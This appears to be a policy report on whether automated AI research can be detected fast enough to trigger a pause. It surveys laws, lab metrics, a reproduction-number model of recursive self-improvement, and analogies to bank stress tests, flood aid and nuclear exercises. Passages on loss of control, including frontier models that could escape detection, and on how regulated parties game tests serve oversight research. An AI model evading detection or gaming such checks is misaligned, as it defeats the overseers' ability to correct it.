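California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. TensorFeed reports that the law's heaviest duties fall on developers of the largest models whose annual revenue is above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Labs must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as they would to automate AI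 research.

The law can make a lab's promises legally binding, but the lab chooses what to promise. For this purpose, OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union. The promise to halt is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as its own approach that sometimes goes further than the law.

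The legal document sets a lower threshold for serious risk than the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers any risk that a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the legal document is vaguer about what OpenAI must do. It places self-improvement under "loss of control" and describes three levels of capability, without tying any level to a particular action. At the highest level, a model outperforms the world's leading experts on most complex projects and can escape detection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. Approval to continue developing a model also depends on acceptable risk, so OpenAI could have to stop, but the document doesn't specify a speed of research that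 would require this.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an obligation to stop. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its major risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of the risks they must consider. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, or fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is a far more serious threat to a big lab than a fine of $1 million.

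In both places, the evidence comes mainly from the lab, which assesses its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains why. A regulator can disagree, but it would first have to know that the lab's research had sped up. In RAND's European exercise, officials couldn't even assess a model that was already on sale.

### Proposals

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

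The three proposals differ in when the government would step in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could be late for automated research, since a lab might use the model internally for months before asking to release it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is also the only one of the three that Transformer describes as letting the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. That would be a legal power over pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development.

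Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have started in mid-2028, probably too late if Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right.

The labs say they want common rules too. They have signed a joint letter on pacing, and OpenAI has suggested that every developer be required to prove its safeguards work before going beyond agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how a lab would pass the first check. A joint slowdown could also create legal problems for the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped set off an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down.

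## Can the triggers be measured in time?

A trigger based on the speed of AI research would probably fire late, because labs can't yet measure that speed both quickly and precisely. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI hadn't doubled the pace of its research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress between 15 July and the review.

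Some measures, such as the computing power AI agents use, are much faster to read. But a lab can use far more computing power without making much more progress.

### What each measure misses

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. At Anthropic it rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts Google and OpenAI at 75% or more. The figure is now nearly useless as a trigger because it can't rise much further, however fast research goes. The share of work that AI leads is more informative. AI leads a task when it does most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August.

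The amount of code can keep rising, but it doesn't measure quality. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must still have made each researcher more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

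Staff estimates of their own speed-up depend on how they interpret the question. The Anthropic staff who reported a fourfold gain in March may have meant their coding alone or all their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the stricter meaning, in which AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

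People can also save a lot of time on work that isn't worth much, so a survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an Anthropic engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The company would never have spent four years on them, so the fixes didn't bring its next model four years closer. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly.

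A controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, would be more reliable. But in February, METR (2026) reported that its latest trial no longer produced reliable results, because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once.

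The success rate on research tasks is closer to a usable trigger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A project that needs both kinds of work still has to wait for people. The success rate could also stay flat while AI takes over more research, if staff hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

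Most of these tasks test whether AI can carry out research, while the ability it most lacks is judging what to do next. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The change over time is more informative than either figure alone, because Anthropic deliberately picked its researchers' mistakes, so the figures don't show that the model has better judgement than they do.

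Another measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. One Anthropic model managed tasks of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The proposal on LessWrong to halt at two-month tasks would be even harder to apply, because someone would have to spend two months on a task to find out that it takes that long, unless METR is willing to estimate the time.

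General capability indices combine many tests into one score, so they take longer to max out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of such an index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

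It's also unclear what a doubling on an index means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that nobody knows whether a point on a capability index represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for heating. An index can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration is a guess. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

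A lab can track the computing power its agents use each day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that this figure measures time, not discoveries. An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method. If agents became more efficient, the figure could fall while research sped up.

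Still, this measure may be the best one for an early trigger, because it's hard to automate research without using a lot of computing power. Bodkin and colleagues mention a recent proposal to cap the computing power labs use for capabilities research. Such a cap wouldn't require anyone to estimate a speed-up, but somebody would have to decide which experiments count toward it.

### Why the readings disagree

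A single lab can truthfully report very different speed-ups, depending on which part of the process it measures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the figures for Anthropic. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up much, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises Cotra's estimate of the gain in labour productivity to about ten times.

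Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models. So gains of twelve, three and two times could all describe the same lab in the same month. A trigger set at a fivefold speed-up, without defining it, would have fired long ago on one reading and be far from firing on another.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. The figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, so its close match with the staff's figure may be partly luck.

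Labs also disagree with one another. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress hadn't sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet The News International reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published in late November.

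Google may really be automating its research more slowly than Anthropic. The two labs could also be assigning credit differently, since a better model usually results from more chips, new ideas and AI assistance together. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

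Outsiders see even less of the acceleration, because labs use their best models internally first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. That argument fails if unreleased models are included. A regulator who waits for a release would therefore measure the pace of research as it was some months earlier.

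### Does each gain lead to a bigger one?

An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI's research ability to produce more than enough further gain to make up for research getting harder. A high speed of research doesn't show that this is happening. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a recursive reproduction number, R, which works rather like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

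R = χa / σ

The term *a* is how much a gain in ability would raise the productivity of research if the lab could use all of it. The fraction χ is the part that gets through testing, human review and training, and so reaches the next model. The last term, σ, is how much harder the gain makes it to find the next improvement. Gains grow from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

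Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 10%, but only half of that gain is realized, and research becomes 4% harder. Then R is 5% divided by 4%, or 1.25. If slow human review meant that only 30% of the gain was realized, R would be 0.75, even though the model would be just as capable.

R could pass 1 without anyone noticing. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to feed into the next model, an extra gain grows by at most 20% every six months, so it takes at least 1.9 years to double. Over a few months this would look like ordinary progress. A lab with R below 1 could be advancing very fast because it had bought more chips. So a trigger based on the pace of progress could fire while R is still below 1, or fail to fire after R has passed it.

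Nobody can estimate R yet. Burtsev writes that existing evidence doesn't determine the value of any of the three terms, and chooses values only to illustrate what could happen. Even modest uncertainty about each term makes R too uncertain to use as a trigger. If *a* is between 5% and 15%, χ between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ between 3% and 6%, R is between 0.25 and 3.5.

A lab could narrow this range by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each team contributes to the next model. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept slightly older AI. But getting a result would take at least one generation of models, and the lab would need to keep repeating the experiment because all three terms change.

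Measuring one lab might not be enough, because labs learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. In Burtsev's model, several labs can each have an R below 1 while the industry as a whole has an R above 1. No single lab would then have a reason to stop, and only someone with data from all of them could see the problem.

### How late would a trigger fire?

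Suppose a trigger requires research to run at five times the old pace for six months, which is one reading of OpenAI's "several months". By the time it fires, the lab has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Each month that managers then spend deliberating adds another five months' worth. If the pace instead grows exponentially from five to ten times the old pace over those six months, the lab makes about 43 months' worth of progress before the trigger fires.

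It would be better to start from the amount of progress that the lab or a regulator is willing to allow before work stops. Dividing that limit by the speed-up gives the time available, and subtracting the time needed to decide and stop gives the longest possible observation window:

window = limit / speed-up − time to decide and stop

If the limit is 12 months of progress at the old pace, a fivefold speed-up reaches it in 2.4 months. If deciding takes a month, about six weeks are left for measuring. A tenfold speed-up leaves six days, and a twelvefold speed-up leaves none. OpenAI can now cut off a model within 35 seconds, so deciding takes up almost all of the time needed to decide and stop.

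Short windows cause false alarms. Suppose a lab's true speed-up is 3.5, well below a threshold of five, but its monthly readings vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 2, so about a third of them are off by more than 2. The lab averages its readings over each window and raises the alarm if the average is above five. The table shows how often chance alone would set off the alarm. It also shows how much progress the lab would make by the time of the decision if its true speed-up were five, the alarm went off at the end of the first window and the decision took a month.

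| Observation window | False alarms per year | Old-pace progress before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 2 months | 0.9 | 15 months |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 20 months |
| 6 months | 0.07 | 35 months |

Of these windows, only the one-month window stays under the 12-month limit. With that window, if each false alarm led to a two-week pause, the lab would lose more than five weeks a year, and after the second pause its managers would probably want a higher threshold. The lab could avoid much of this delay by responding to a first alarm with a less disruptive step, such as an urgent outside check of the data, and pausing only if the check confirmed the alarm.

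The table also understates how long the alarm would take to go off. When the true speed-up is exactly five, the average comes out below five half the time, and the lab carries on for another window. Real readings could be noisier too. METR had about a year of scores, and its range still ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

With a range that wide, much depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace, or two on METR's index. On METR's figures, a rule that fires as soon as the range includes two would have fired by November. A rule that fires when the central estimate reaches two would not have, and a rule that requires the whole range to be above two would have been even further from firing. A lab or regulator needs to choose the rule in advance, or each side will choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

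Forecasting can shorten the wait, because Anthropic's threshold is also met if the company expects progress to double, without months of observing it. But forecasters can miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What researchers think of red lines

Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group disagreed about whether it would help to set red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them.

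One objection to precise thresholds is that, as a forecasting researcher put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. In 2023, for example, "AI writes 80% of a frontier lab's code" might have seemed a sensible red line for self-improvement. Anthropic had crossed it by May 2026, but people there still chose the research directions and judged the results. A vague red line such as "autonomous self-improvement" stays closer to the danger, but a lab can argue indefinitely about whether it has crossed the line.

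Another worry was that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or too late to help. A researcher at a frontier lab expected that any threshold set now could look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. A former lab researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is also an argument for them, since a crude rule leaves a lab less room to argue for an exception.

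Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency, often without being asked about it. They wanted labs to report how far the labs had automated their research and what they used their models for internally. Such reports would make any later trigger easier to design, but wouldn't stop anything by themselves. The interviews predate most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some of these researchers may have changed their minds.

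Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring whether people understand a lab's research, rather than how fast it moves. Independent auditors would pick a piece of the research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This test works at any pace, and it measures almost directly one of the main dangers, that people lose track of what AI is building. It wouldn't catch research that people fully understand but that moves too fast for the rest of the world to prepare.

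### Relying on the labs' data

Almost every figure for the speed of AI research comes from a company with a stake in the result. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's June figures. Reporting a large speed-up impresses investors, while reporting a small one postpones the safeguards that crossing a threshold would require.

METR's assessment is the closest thing to an independent check. Its staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published version, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider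 would need to estimate R.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace would be useful to its rivals. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

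*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it did not show how close the company was to its threshold. Benzinga (2026) does report that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer detecting improvements.

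Public experiments avoid this dependence. METR has studied the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and sorted the improvements into those made by people and those made by AI agents. Anyone can check the contest's record. But a method that speeds up a tiny model may not work on a frontier model, and the contest doesn't show what labs do with their unreleased models. Outsiders need access to the labs to learn that. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could refuse next time.

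## How do other fields turn scenarios into binding action?

In some fields, a scenario or forecast leads to action even if the people in charge would prefer to wait. American regulators set a legal requirement for a bank based on its projected losses in an imaginary recession. The UN has released flood aid based on a forecast, and American nuclear plants must correct the mistakes their staff make in emergency exercises. London's flood plan is less binding, because reaching a threshold only prompts officials to make a decision. None of these arrangements could be copied for AI without big changes.

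### Bank stress tests

In early 2009, investors couldn't tell which big American banks were solvent, so they assumed the worst about all of them. The government responded by testing the 19 most important ones. Officials wrote a scenario in which the recession was deeper and longer than forecasters expected, and estimated how much each bank would lose in it. Ten banks needed another $75 billion between them and had six months to raise it. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that nine found private money in time. Barr worked at the Treasury during the test and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve.

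Barr thinks the test succeeded partly because the government was ready to put public money into the banks. A bank that failed the test therefore had a way to recover, which the managers of Beta Co lacked.

A 2010 law made the tests a regular event. At first, the Federal Reserve could block a bank's payments to shareholders if its results or its planning were too weak. Since 2020, a formula has turned the results into a requirement for capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The formula is:

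buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the scenario + a year's planned dividends

If the answer is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%.

In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third and share prices halved. The Federal Reserve ran each bank's data through its own models, so two banks with the same loans got the same losses on them. The figures for Morgan Stanley, from the test results and the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), were:

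| Step | Percentage of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Fall in the capital ratio | 3.0 |
| A year's planned dividends | about 1.3 |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.3 |
| Minimum for every bank | 4.5 |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | 3.0 |
| Total requirement | 11.8 |

Morgan Stanley (2025) reported a ratio of 15.0% that June, 3.2 points above its requirement. If a bank falls below its requirement, limits on shareholder payouts and discretionary bonuses apply automatically, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to impose them.

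A bank can appeal its capital buffer, but only within 15 days and with detailed reasons. Morgan Stanley's preliminary buffer was 5.1%. The bank made 14 arguments against this figure, and experts who had not built or run the models reviewed them. The Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025) accepted two, including one about the assumption that every bank would recover 10% of what it was owed if its largest trading partner defaulted. The Federal Reserve published its reasons, with some details removed, so other banks could see what kind of argument works.

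Large banks' capital ratios have risen from about 5% in the financial crisis to 12% or more. Barr says the stress test contributed directly, and it probably did, but regulators also raised the minimum and introduced the surcharge in those years. For many banks, the test now adds nothing to the requirement. Of the 33 banks on the 2026 list, 14 have the lowest possible buffer, two of them only because they don't yet have a buffer based on a test. The other 12 include JPMorgan Chase, whose ratio fell by just 1.5 points in the 2025 scenario.

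The test also covers only the dangers its designers choose. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank had grown too recently to have taken the test, but the main scenario probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because interest rates fell in that scenario.

### How banks game the test

In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely. Barr says they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little real protection, because a bank would have to keep renewing them as a recession began, when the price would soar. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

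A test that measures positions on a single day is also fragile. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that unusual trading positions had greatly improved some banks' results in the 2025 test, which measured positions on a date in early October 2024. It attributed these positions to their clients' behaviour, so the banks may not have been gaming the test, but a bank that wanted to look safe could deliberately take such positions for a day.

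Banks could game the stress test more easily if they knew its models, and they have now won the right to see them. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the test was too opaque given that it sets banks' capital requirements. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models in full and inviting comments every year on its scenarios and any major changes to the models. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks could then plan better and lend more.

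In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), Barr compared this to handing out the questions before an exam. He predicted that each round of comments would tend to make the test easier, because banks would object when a model overstated their losses and keep quiet when it understated them. He also expected banks to neglect their own risk management and crowd into assets for which the models project low losses. In one precedent, a formulaic stress test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to capture their growing risks before 2008.

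The reform has already suspended the link between the stress test and banks' capital requirements. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so that new buffers would be based on models the public had commented on. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected to keeping buffers at "outdated levels". The test still took place in June, and banks absorbed $708 billion of hypothetical losses, but the results did not change any bank's requirement.

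*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the final rules passed by six votes to one in September. From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two tests. The Federal Reserve expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing their overall level much (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). But if a bank suddenly takes on much more risk, its buffer will reflect only half of the increase in the first year.

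Barr would rather separate the two functions. A fixed rule would set the capital requirement, at a higher level than today's floor for banks that trade a lot, and the test would again be used to find hidden weaknesses. Supervisors could then change the scenarios freely and keep the models secret, but the requirement would match each bank's risks less closely. Anyone designing a binding exercise faces a dilemma, because the more a result hurts a company, the stronger the company's claim to know in advance how the result will be worked out.

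### Aid that arrives before the flood

In July 2020, the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million for people along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before the worst of that year's monsoon floods reached them. Aid agencies normally raise money after a disaster, when television coverage has prompted people to donate. In this case, the fund, the agencies and the forecasters had agreed beforehand on the forecast threshold for releasing the money, the budget and what each agency would do.

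The trigger had two stages. The first required a forecast, about ten days ahead, of at least a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year river flow, and it set off preparations such as checking lists of recipients. The second required Bangladesh's own five-day forecast to show the river rising 85 centimetres above the official danger level. The forecasts crossed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July, and the money followed almost at once.

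The World Food Programme then sent more than 23,000 households about $53 each by mobile phone. Other agencies handed out animal feed, watertight storage drums and hygiene kits. The scheme tied payments to much the same kind of warning as in Wack's monsoon example.

The two stages reduce the cost of false alarms. A forecast with a 50% chance of being right is a reasonable basis for checking phone numbers, but handing out cash on that basis would be expensive.

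*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the payments by comparing households that received them with similar households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on bad terms. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, and it provides less evidence on how much better early cash is than the same cash a month later.

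The agencies would find it hard to game this trigger because they don't produce the forecasts. The greater danger is that the measure doesn't match what people are suffering. In 2016, Malawi had drought insurance that would pay out if a computer model estimated that enough people were affected. The model estimated about 20,000, although millions needed food. It was based on farmers growing a slow-ripening maize, but many had switched to a faster one that needed rain at a different time. It took months for the insurer to correct the model and pay about $8 million.

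Malawi got its money because someone could overrule the model. A right to override a trigger usually lets the people bound by it escape their commitment, but it can also allow action when the trigger should have fired but didn't.

Nobody could have sued the UN fund if it had withheld the money. But it had little reason to withhold it, because it had already set the money aside and would have had to explain to its partners why it was ignoring a forecast they had all agreed to trust.

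### Exercises at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have to hold a full emergency exercise every two years. The rules date from after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when the plant's owner and the authorities gave the public confused and contradictory information.

Each plant has a list of thresholds, such as a radiation reading or the loss of a cooling system, each assigned to one of four classes of emergency. Once the instruments show a threshold has been crossed, staff have 15 minutes to declare the right class and another 15 to notify state and local officials. In the most serious class, they must also recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave. The exercise tests whether staff can do all this correctly during a simulated accident.

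Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watch the plant's staff, while FEMA assesses the state and the surrounding counties. The plant must correct any weaknesses the exercise reveals. If the NRC finds that preparations no longer give reasonable assurance that people could be protected, and the problems aren't fixed within four months, the Commission has to decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. Plants also report how often their staff make the key decisions accurately and on time, and a score below 90% brings closer supervision.

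The pandemic exercises had no enforcement like this. The threat of closure has led people to act. In 1983, the NRC threatened to close the two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, because of gaps in local emergency plans. One county had withdrawn from the planning. The state arranged to take the county's place, and the reactors stayed open.

The NRC can also relax its rules. Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that nobody could evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant in time, and refused to take part in emergency planning. In 1987, the NRC changed its rules so it could assume local officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. Shoreham's owner still gave up the plant two years later because political opposition had made it too costly to continue. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the NRC let plants postpone emergency exercises, though each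 postponed exercise needed a formal exemption and a new date.

The main way to game the exercise is to make it predictable. The plant's owner writes the scenario, and for years most scenarios ended with a large release of radioactive material, because that gave every team something to do. Staff learned to expect each class of emergency in turn and could prepare for the next one before the instruments showed a need to. Since 2011, the NRC has required more variety over an eight-year cycle, including attacks, accidents that escalate quickly, and accidents with little or no release.

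It's unclear how many lives these exercises would save. No accident at an American plant has required people to evacuate since 1979, so nobody has been able to compare a plant's exercise scores with its performance in a real emergency. The exercises do show that staff who have practised can apply thresholds in 15 minutes, a skill the officials in RAND's European exercise lacked.

### Flood defences for London

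The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, protects about 1.4 million people from tidal floods. The sea could rise by less than a metre this century or, in the worst case the planners considered, by 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case immediately could waste billions of pounds, but London could flood if the defences were built only for the best case.

The planners instead drew up several sequences of projects, known as adaptive pathways. They begin with much the same steps, such as maintaining the existing walls, and later split into options like improving the Thames Barrier or building a new one further downstream. Ten indicators show when to choose, including sea level, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes and how much riverside land developers have built on.

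The threshold for a decision has to come well before the defences become inadequate. London's current barrier went into operation almost 30 years after the 1953 North Sea flood that prompted it. If a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build and London will need it in 2070, officials must decide by 2040. If the sea rises faster and London needs it in 2060, the deadline moves to 2030. Setting the deadline therefore requires estimating both how soon the danger will arrive and how long the response will take.

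Monitoring has already changed the plan. In its 2023 update, the Environment Agency brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and asked for a decision about the barrier by 2040. But these are only changes to a plan. Nobody knows whether ministers in 2040 will approve a project that costs billions and mainly benefits people 30 years later, and no outside body can make them. If they refuse, their successors will have to deal with a greater risk of flooding.

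The Environment Agency partly controls some indicators. Engineers want to limit closures of the Thames Barrier to about 50 a year, because it needs time for maintenance. In the wet winter of 2013–14, it closed 50 times, mostly to make room for river water rather than to stop high tides. The agency can reduce closures by no longer closing the barrier for river floods. That would preserve the barrier, but it would also keep the number of closures below its threshold while people upstream became less safe, unless they got other defences first.

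### The features that make an arrangement binding

The arrangements that work best have an agreed measure, an action that is already funded, an outside judge and consequences for ignoring the result.

| | Measure | Who pays for the action | Judge | Cost of ignoring it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank stress test | Fall in the capital ratio | The bank's shareholders | Federal Reserve | Limits on payouts and bonuses | Federal Reserve, with published reasons |
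| Flood aid | Forecast flow and water level | UN fund, in advance | Forecasters | Broken agreement with partners | The fund |
| Nuclear exercise | Speed and accuracy of staff decisions | The plant's owner, states and counties | NRC and FEMA | Possible shutdown | NRC, by formal exemption |
| Thames plan | Ten indicators | Future governments, mostly | None outside government | More floods later | Ministers |

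These features can partly make up for one another. The Bangladesh scheme had no legal penalty, but it hardly needed one, because funding was arranged in advance and the forecasters had nothing to gain from a false alarm. Under the nuclear rules, the company has to pay for corrections it would rather avoid, so the regulator must be able to threaten serious penalties. The Thames plan has good measures but no advance funding or outside judge, which makes it the most likely to stall.

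The bank stress test has all four features, yet it went a year without affecting any bank's capital requirement because the Federal Reserve, which judges the results, changed the rules. Outsiders noticed because the Fed had to vote in public and Barr published his dissent, but that didn't prevent the freeze on requirements.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Bank regulators and flood forecasters can draw on long records. The Federal Reserve bases its main scenario on American recessions since the Second World War and fits its models to data from many banks. Forecasters on the Jamuna know how large a one-in-five-year flow is because people have measured the river for decades. But nobody has seen a lab fully automate its research, so a formula that turned a lab's simulated speed-up into a required reserve for safety work would rest mostly on guesses.

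This problem affects nuclear exercises less. Serious nuclear accidents are also rare, but inspectors can check whether staff declared an emergency within 15 minutes without knowing how likely an accident is. Inspectors could judge an AI lab similarly, by checking whether its staff recognised when an agreed threshold had been reached and stopped the right jobs. This would test the lab's response, but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

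There are far fewer frontier labs than big banks, so they would be easier to supervise one by one but harder to compare, since a regulator couldn't estimate normal behaviour from three or four companies with different methods. The labs are also spread across several countries. The Federal Reserve can impose the same scenario on every large bank that operates in the United States, including the American arms of foreign banks, so no bank loses business there by complying. An American rule for AI wouldn't bind a lab in China, so American labs could fall behind by complying. Flood aid in Bangladesh avoids this problem because nobody there falls behind a rival by acting on a forecast.

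The bank test is also far too slow. It measured trading positions in early October 2024, published results in June 2025 and changed requirements in October 2025. At a speed-up factor of 4, a lab would make four years' worth of progress in that time. It would make 16 months' worth in the four months the NRC allows for corrections, and 120 years' worth over the Thames plan's 30 years. Only the UN's payment, which followed within hours of the forecast, and the 15-minute declaration at a nuclear plant are quick enough, and in both cases people had settled what to do beforehand.

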